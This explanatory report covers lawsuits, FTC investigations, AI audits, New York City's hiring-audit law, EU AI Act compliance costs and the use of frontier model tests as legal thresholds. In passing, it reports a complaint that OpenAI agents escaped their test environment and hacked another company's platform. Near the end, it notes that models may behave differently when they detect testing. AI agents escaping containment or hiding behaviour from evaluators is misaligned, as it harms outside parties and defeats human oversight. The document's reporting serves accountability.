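Public enforcers can often act on a misleading statement alone, while private claimants have to prove an injury. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

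Consumer protection law can hold companies to promises that no AI law required them to make. A developer may have no legal duty to say that its chatbot is suitable for teenagers, but it can be liable if it says so falsely. OpenAI has said that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

The states' suits against OpenAI could lead to payments far above the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) compares them with earlier suits against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over social media and teenagers. Meta also promised stronger safety measures, but that promise didn't bind its competitors, whereas a regulator's rule would have.

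The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had power over unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In September 2025 it used a separate power to order seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they limited harm to children. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents in an investigation that had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

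The FTC's demands to AI companies each ran to more than 50 pages. They sought records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

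So the FTC could start investigating without a new law, and can compel evidence that the Midas Project could only request. Its sanctions are weaker than its powers of investigation, because it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order against the company and then seek penalties if the company violates that order. A broad statute also gives the agency a lot of choice about whom to pursue, and Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

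The most ambitious use of a general statute so far is a lawsuit under California's law against unfair business practices. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI agents escaping their test environment in July and hacking another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It also cites an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report to Philadelphia police.

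This suit lacks much of what makes courts attractive. The incidents have already happened, but the groups want protection from worse ones, so a judge would have to forecast catastrophic risk with fewer experts than a regulator has. California law also requires private claimants to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge, and organisations whose main concern is public safety may find that requirement difficult to meet.

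### What an audit is worth in court

An assessment or audit can help either side in a lawsuit. If the company in the worked example tested its chatbot, found the 5% risk and installed the $2 million safeguard, the records are good evidence that it took reasonable care. If it found the same risk and did nothing, the records are very strong evidence for the injured person's case.

Plaintiffs use such records in a suit over the death of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son murdered her after long conversations with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short (Fortune, 2025). The eight states likewise use OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

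A company may try to keep such records out of court by commissioning the audit through its legal department and claiming that it is confidential legal advice. It may also choose not to test, as the hotel chain's lawyer might advise. Strict liability weakens the temptation to avoid testing, because a company pays for a defect whether or not it knew about it. Lawmakers can also reward companies for looking for problems. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.

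Some proposals would go further and make a successful audit a safe harbour, or protection from liability. With complete immunity, the company in the example could pay $500,000 for a lenient audit, skip the $2 million safeguard and leave the public with the full $5 million in expected injuries. California's SB 813 avoids this by making an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. A jury could still hear that the auditor never tested conversations about self-harm, or that the company changed the model a week after the audit.

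## Objections that these procedures do too little or cost too much

Outside court, people usually hear only that a company passed its audit, not what the auditor left untested. Some critics therefore think audits and assessments can be worse than nothing, because they make harmful systems look acceptable. Other critics, many closer to industry, think the same procedures cost too much and were introduced before anyone knew how to carry them out.

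### False assurance

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu describe "audit-washing", in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim that it follows laws or ethical norms. In one of their examples, Google had to submit outside assessments of its privacy programme after a settlement with the FTC. Such assessments measure a company only against its own goals. One of them suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times during the period it covered.

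A harsh audit can also achieve little. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020. In their final report, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nothing obliged it to adopt any.

Better auditors and real penalties would deal with both cases, but they wouldn't answer critics who say that auditors take a system's purpose for granted. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants' facial expressions for enthusiasm and passes 150 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women. Both rates are 25%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If facial expressions don't predict who will be a good receptionist, the audit has made a worthless test look respectable. An auditor could also check the predictions, but some people would object to an employer judging them by their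 faces even if the predictions were accurate.

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, which had published the 2018 proposal for impact assessments, argued that audits, assessments and access to company data were crowding out outright bans on harmful practices. Companies can treat procedures as a cost of doing business, and several of the largest had already built their own auditing tools. The institute also objected that bias tests mostly compare numbers under laboratory conditions and leave out how an employer or police force uses its power over people.

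Involving the people affected is a common remedy, but AI Now thinks it can give the most work to those with the fewest resources. In the hotel example, a rejected applicant might spend an evening commenting, unpaid, on a tool the chain has already decided to buy.

Defenders of audits can point to cases where a clear standard made a difference. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, a public body, reported that six of nine government algorithms had failed its checks against a publicly available framework. This followed a scandal in which an algorithm for detecting benefits fraud had wrongly penalised thousands of families. AI Now itself approves of inspections that look for breaches of a defined rule, and credits outsiders' audits such as *Gender Shades* with energising campaigns against harmful AI. Its criticism is therefore most convincing when the company being audited chooses the standard,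 as frontier developers do under the Illinois law.

### Records that change the work

Audits need records, and keeping records can change what people do. *Accountability Capture* uses its title phrase to describe how organisations rearrange their work so that they can document it for someone else, and the side effects of doing so. It builds on Philip Agre's 1993 theory of how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. One example is "coffee badging", in which employees swipe into the office to satisfy an attendance record and then leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

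Similarly, if a law made the hotel chain's recruiters write down a reason whenever they overrode the hiring tool, a busy recruiter with 264 CVs might find it quicker to agree with the tool every time. An auditor would then see very few overrides and might conclude that the tool was working well.

To find out whether such effects occur, the researchers recruited and screened 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 complete responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

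Of the 100, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. In 47 cases, the organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a reason to be careful about what they record.

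The survey shows that evasion happens, but not how common it is. The respondents were volunteers describing their own workplaces, and there was no comparison group of organisations without such records. Only 31 gave legal or regulatory compliance as a reason for keeping the records, so much of the survey concerns ordinary management rather than AI law. Taken at face value, the results are also fairly favourable to record-keeping.

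### Prohibition and consent

If a system shouldn't exist, the obvious remedy is to ban it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act does this for a short list of uses. The European Commission proposed the first bans in 2021, arguing that existing law didn't protect people well enough from systems that manipulate them subliminally or exploit vulnerable groups, or from general social scoring by public authorities. More than 60 NGOs had asked for prohibitions. The final list also covers most systems that infer people's emotions at work, which would probably rule out a hiring tool that scores facial expressions.

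If a hiring tool is banned, a rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that the tool caused her rejection, and nobody has to decide what impact ratio is acceptable. But a regulator still has to find out what the tool does, so enforcing a ban requires some of the same records and inspections as the procedures it replaces.

The European Commission considered banning all remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces. It decided against this because a complete ban would also prevent narrow uses such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. In its public consultation, 28% of all respondents wanted a general ban, compared with 55% of the private citizens who took part. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they suggest that support for a ban varies a lot between groups.

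Some critics would rather let the public decide case by case. For real consent, the public would need the power to refuse a system, for example through a city council vote before the police buy it. AI Now warns that people may mistake participation in an audit for democratic control. But even with a vote, a majority could still approve facial recognition that police will use mainly in a few neighbourhoods where most residents oppose it.

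The claim that procedures crowd out bans has at least one counterexample. In 2026 the EU passed a law that postponed its procedures for high-risk systems and added a ban on apps that make non-consensual sexual images, and the ban took effect first.

### What compliance costs

The opposite criticism is that these procedures cost too much. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 upfront for each high-risk system, plus €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. These figures leave out the quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider must use to keep its products compliant. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the Commission's cost study, estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance.

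Whether a company already has such a system makes an enormous difference to its initial costs:

| Initial cost of one high-risk system | Company with a quality management system | Company that needs a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verification | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| Quality management system | – | €193,000–330,000 |
| Total | €9,000–14,500 | €202,000–344,500 |

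A company with ten high-risk products could spread the largest cost over all of them, at no more than €33,000 each, while a start-up with one product would have to recover the whole cost from that product. This is the strongest part of the argument that the Act favours large firms.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the draft AI Act, estimated that compliance would cost a small business up to €400,000. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) presents the centre's argument that the Act's long lists of high-risk uses and duties would make it expensive. CEPS replied that the centre had misreported CEPS's figures, and that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount.

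Estimates for the whole economy differed even more. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, while the centre expected more than €10 billion a year. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official called the centre's estimates "largely overstated" and said it had counted too many systems as high-risk.

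Two assumptions explain much of the disagreement. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left quality management out of the costs because they believed most AI companies already had it. The Commission also assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, challenged that share because he thought the draft's definition was too broad for a figure of around 10%. If the true share were 30% rather than 10%, three times as many systems would incur the costs.

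Even the Commission's supporting study can be read as more pessimistic about compliance costs than the Commission. According to DataGuidance, the study estimates that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment. The Commission's summary puts the cost at up to 4–5%, plus 2–5% for verification. The gap probably reflects different assumptions about how much of the work companies would do anyway.

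Nobody can yet compare these forecasts with actual costs, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules. The forecasts also leave out any harm the rules prevent. The Commission refused to exempt small companies because a small developer's software can affect millions of people.

### Rules ahead of standards and auditors

Companies also find it hard to budget for duties that nobody has fully specified. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act's faults lie in its design, so postponing it only prolongs the uncertainty. The harmonised standards, once they exist, will have to cover fields as different as health care and policing, and a standard that works in health care may be nearly meaningless in policing. Few notified bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. Raposo concludes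 that the uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time, and doubts that such rules protect fundamental rights any better. But she praises the new ban on sexual images because it addresses a specific problem.

The European Commission conceded part of this when it proposed the delay, saying that missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs. But Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. On this view, the member states' delays matter more than the missing standards, because the law can't work without national authorities to enforce it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the EU should have supplied guidance, resources and standards instead of reopening safeguards that had not yet started to apply.

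Vague terms cause similar trouble in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the term "critical safety incident", in OpenAI's proposal for frontier models, with those in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. California's SB 53 avoids some of this vagueness by defining its incidents in detail.

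Auditors were also scarce in 2022, when Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, counted only 10 to 20 reputable AI auditing firms, according to Goodman and Tréhu. That September, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, told a House hearing that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks.

The history of financial auditing gives a good reason to require AI audits before the profession is mature. England first required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or established training. In the United States, independent audits became standard in the financial markets only after Congress required them of public companies in the 1930s. These requirements created demand that helped build the profession. Early clients may still have paid for some poor audits,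 and Congress had to tighten oversight again after the Enron scandal.

### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* describes an earlier accusation that the company was using "fear-mongering" to promote state rules that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing".

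Sacks renewed the charge after Amodei outlined his plan for pacing frontier AI. The argument in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) is that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and embedded evaluators, but firms that make many small custom models for businesses cannot.

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. In September he told the leading companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval regime or an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). However, competitors that agree to restrict what they build may be breaking antitrust law, which is why they would want an exemption. Liability is also weakest for losses larger than the company can pay.

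In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, for a similar reason but doesn't want less regulation. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the plan is sound. Which companies would have to comply matters more. If Congress limited Amodei's plan to the largest developers, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do with their heaviest duties, most of the small firms Sacks has in mind would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. Extending the rules to those models would make Sacks's objection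 about costs much stronger.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these claims are factual, even where nobody has good data yet:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Audits give false assurance | What courts, regulators and outside researchers later find in systems that passed |
| Record-keeping distorts the work | Staff decisions before and after a new recording duty, compared with similar teams that have none |
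| Procedures crowd out bans | Whether legislatures that require audits go on to prohibit fewer uses |
| Compliance costs hurt small firms most | Actual spending by size of firm once the EU's high-risk rules apply |
| Frontier rules entrench the leaders | New entrants and market shares before and after the rules, and growth just below the thresholds |

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. If researchers established that facial expressions predict who will be a good receptionist equally well for men and women, people could still think it degrading for an employer to use them. A cost estimate also can't show how much a developer should have to spend to prevent one unfair rejection. Whether to start enforcement before the standards are finished is a political decision about whom to protect first, because waiting leaves applicants exposed to bad hiring tools, while early enforcement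 makes developers pay for some precautions that may turn out to be useless.

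## Do organisations comply when they decide whether a rule covers them?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other AI law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers the software it uses.

### What an employer has to do

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law covers screening as well as the final choice. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs attached to an office there. It doesn't apply to software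 that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people haven't applied yet.

A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

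If the hotel chain ranks applicants by a formula that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and availability 30% each, the law applies. If the chain changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for experience and 33% for availability, the law no longer applies, although the same software still scores every applicant. Nobody outside the company could tell which formula it was using.

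For a covered tool, the auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool passes 45% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The law sets no passing score, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't show how a tool treats older applicants like those in the Workday case.

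Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap among the top candidates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

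The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before it uses the tool, though a general notice on its website is enough. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out", but DCWP's rule doesn't require employers to offer another selection process.

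According to the law on intro.nyc, a first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,500. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, and these could in theory add hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large employer.

### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023, searching as if they were applying for jobs. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, the students found 14 reports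 and 12 notices.

The sample doesn't represent all the city's employers. Most of the names came from a list of organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The researchers added employers already known to have posted audits, which probably pushed the count up. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit report and can't tell what its absence means. An employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere the students didn't find. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Only some of these are violations,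 and a job applicant can't tell which explanation applies.

The researchers then emailed employers through Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, to ask what they had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for New York jobs. Those 23 answers are the most direct evidence on how employers classify themselves, but nobody checked them, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to reply.

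The reports that employers did publish looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Yet in a companion interview study, auditors' employees said that many tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began searching.

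An employer that pays for an audit and hides it probably isn't confused about whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues suggest that its lawyers may prefer the risk of a city fine to the risk of handing evidence to a claimant or to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law. They note that federal cases can cost far more than the city's fines. But the settlement they cite, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, was for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines. Hiding the audit therefore makes most sense for an employer that doesn't expect the city to investigate.

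### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports that 31 organisations had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

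In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This share is much higher than the other study's nine low ratios out of 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread at random, an audit that reports 20 ratios has about a 38% chance of including at least one low one. The larger sample may account for the rest of the difference. So some employers do publish unflattering results, but these figures don't show how many others keep theirs private.

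The reports also show how well employers comply once they act as if the law applies to them. The summary must include the date the employer first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. A narrow definition can't explain missing information in a report the employer chose to publish. The researchers also found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool or let the annual audit lapse.

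Even an audit that follows the rules may give readers little information about the employer that posted it. An auditor can pool data from several customers of the same vendor, and the employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the scores for the invented applicants in the test data. With enough applicants, random scores will put every group's ratio close to 1.0, whatever the actual tool does.

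Missing information about applicants can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool passes 90 of 200 men (45%) and 80 of 200 women (40%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 80 out of 250, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.71.

In the sample, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same worst-case assumption to the audits that disclosed how many applicants this affected, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. That assumption puts all of these applicants in one group, which is very unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure dropped to 28%.

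### The city's enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guide asks complainants to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will usually know none of this, and the law doesn't let applicants sue for a missing audit.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that DCWP, which she then headed, had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and took an "education-first" approach.

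Six months later, an audit by the New York State Comptroller suggested one reason for the lack of complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. In one case the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

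The Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. DCWP's staff hadn't used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

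All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, and DCWP had found them through the work of researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the city checked employers that had published audits, but it does not cover the much larger number that had not.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully all the problems the state had found.

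Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more under the existing law. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, notes that DCWP's commissioner has subpoena power, so the main obstacle was probably money and priorities.

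Both have since changed. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a week. That campaign was about predatory agencies rather than algorithms, but it shows that DCWP can look for violations without waiting for complaints. However, DCWP knew where to find the agencies because they were registered businesses, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to register their hiring tools.

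The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. WilmerHale now advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 looks more likely than it did in mid-2025, when Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. But the change so far consists mostly of money, staff and stated plans.

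### Public bodies that report on themselves

A private employer that publishes a low impact ratio may be sued over it. A government department usually takes a smaller risk when it discloses that it uses an AI system, so if departments also report late or incompletely, fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, in addition to the scored impact assessments it requires for automated decisions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies. Departments use 86% of the systems internally. The entries give each system's purpose, main users, developer and data sources, but Das and colleagues found that they obscure how much discretion staff have, how staff are trained and how staff deal with uncertain results, which someone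 would need to know to challenge a decision.

The study examined how the register describes AI systems, so it can't show how many systems departments left out. Researchers could look for missing systems by comparing the register with government contracts and published impact assessments. But the register includes early projects and back-office tools as well as systems that affect the public, so a department gains less by arguing that its software plays only a minor part in a decision.

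In the United States, memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires most federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. They must also test and assess "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies classify their own systems, so an official could avoid the testing and assessment by describing a score as one factor among many, as the hotel chain could. To make that harder, the memo lists uses that count as high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise.

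An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, but must do so in writing, inform the budget office and publish a summary of the reasons. Journalists and members of Congress can then question the decision. In New York, employers don't have to tell anyone when they decide the law doesn't apply to them.

This advantage depends on agencies listing their systems properly. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked inventories made under an earlier requirement and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories.

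In Britain, central government departments have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. The government made this mandatory in February 2024, but only as a policy, with no statute or fines to enforce it. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. As in New York, we can't tell from the low count how many tools were missing, because nobody had an independent list of the tools departments were using.

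New York City's own agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under a separate law, and in March 2026 they listed a record number. The increase could mean that agencies were using more AI or reporting it better. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, from September, which drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools.

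### Telling the causes apart

Weak detection is the best-documented reason for New York's low numbers, because the Comptroller's staff found that complaints were misdirected and that the city had missed violations. The narrow definition probably matters too, since 23 of 26 employers said the law didn't cover them. But some may be wrong, and nobody outside those companies has checked how they use their scores. There is less reason to blame the size of the fines, because employers have paid hardly any.

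The right remedy depends on why employers are silent. If most of them really are outside the law, inspections won't produce many more audits, and the council would have to widen the definition. If they misclassify their tools, either someone has to check their reasoning or the law has to cover any software that scores applicants, however the employer uses the score. Wright and colleagues favour covering all such software because it removes most of the employer's discretion.

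Random inspections would show how many employers post no audit because the law doesn't cover them, and how many are breaking it. Suppose DCWP picked 400 employers at random and required each to disclose its hiring software and how recruiters weigh the results. It might find that 300 are outside the law, 80 use a covered tool without publishing an audit, and 20 have published one. Then 5% of all the employers would have posted an audit, about the same as in the Cornell study, and 20% of those covered would have complied. If instead 360 were outside the law, 20 had failed to publish and 20 had published, the posting rate would still be 5%, but compliance among covered employers would be 50%.

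Inspectors could then ask the employers in breach why they hadn't published an audit, and check the answers against internal emails. An employer that misread the rule after taking legal advice would be a different case from one that had an audit but hadn't published it. It would be easier to start with vendors' customer lists, which show who bought the scoring software, even though the law doesn't make vendors responsible for the audit.

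The effects of detection and fines are harder to separate. An employer that cares only about money will compare the cost of an audit with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If an audit costs $20,000 and the fine for a year is $546,500, a 4% chance of paying the fine makes the audit worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected fine is about $550, and it would still be far below the cost of the audit if the fine were tripled.

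DCWP could test this by randomly dividing employers into three groups. The first would get a letter explaining the law in plain language, the second would get the same letter with a warning that inspectors would visit one in ten of them, and the third would get no letter. If the explanation alone led to more published audits, some employers hadn't understood the law. If only the letter with the warning worked, employers had probably been counting on not getting caught. To test whether larger fines help, the council would have to raise them while DCWP kept inspections at the same level.

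Changes in federal policy offer a rough test of whether employers hide low ratios because they fear lawsuits. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attack on legal protection against hiring practices that have unequal effects. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, opposes the change. If fear of the EEOC was keeping audits private, employers should have published more low ratios since the president's executive order on the subject in April 2025. But private claimants can still sue, and New York has its own discrimination laws, so some employers would still have a reason not to publish a low ratio.

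## Can the tests bear the weight the law puts on them?

Even if every employer in New York published its bias audit, applicants would learn only what an impact ratio can show, though that ratio usually comes from real hiring decisions. Frontier AI laws, by contrast, mainly address harms that haven't happened yet, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so testers have to invent a task that stands in for the harm.

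### From a test score to a legal duty

Suppose lawmakers worry that a model could help inexperienced criminals break into hospital networks. Testers turn that risk into something they can measure by building 40 simulated networks and counting how many the model gets into. If the count reaches a threshold of 20, the developer has to add safeguards before release.

China's standard for chatbots is unusual in setting pass marks. The American state laws and the EU AI Act use the amount of computing that went into training to help identify the models subject to the heaviest duties. Computing is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's SB 53 then lets the developer choose its own tests and thresholds.

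The simulated networks may be a poor substitute for a hospital. Leaving out security staff who watch for intruders makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while leaving out the chance to trick an employee into giving away a password may make it look safer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues for outside scrutiny of frontier developers, therefore recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of just checking the ones a company has picked.

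The choice of task can affect how capable a model appears. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pre-release test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Someone who saw only the software results could have overestimated the model's research ability.

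Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip the model, and on how many attempts they allow. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of breaking into each simulated network on a single attempt. It will get into about four of the 40, far below the threshold. If testers allow ten independent attempts at each network, its chance rises to 65% and it will get into about 26, which is over the threshold. Ten attempts may be realistic for a criminal who can fail unnoticed, but not for one who gets locked out after the first mistake.

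A legal test would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. Otherwise a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test a badly equipped model. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) raised this as its main objection to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the result is 1.97 and the threshold is 2

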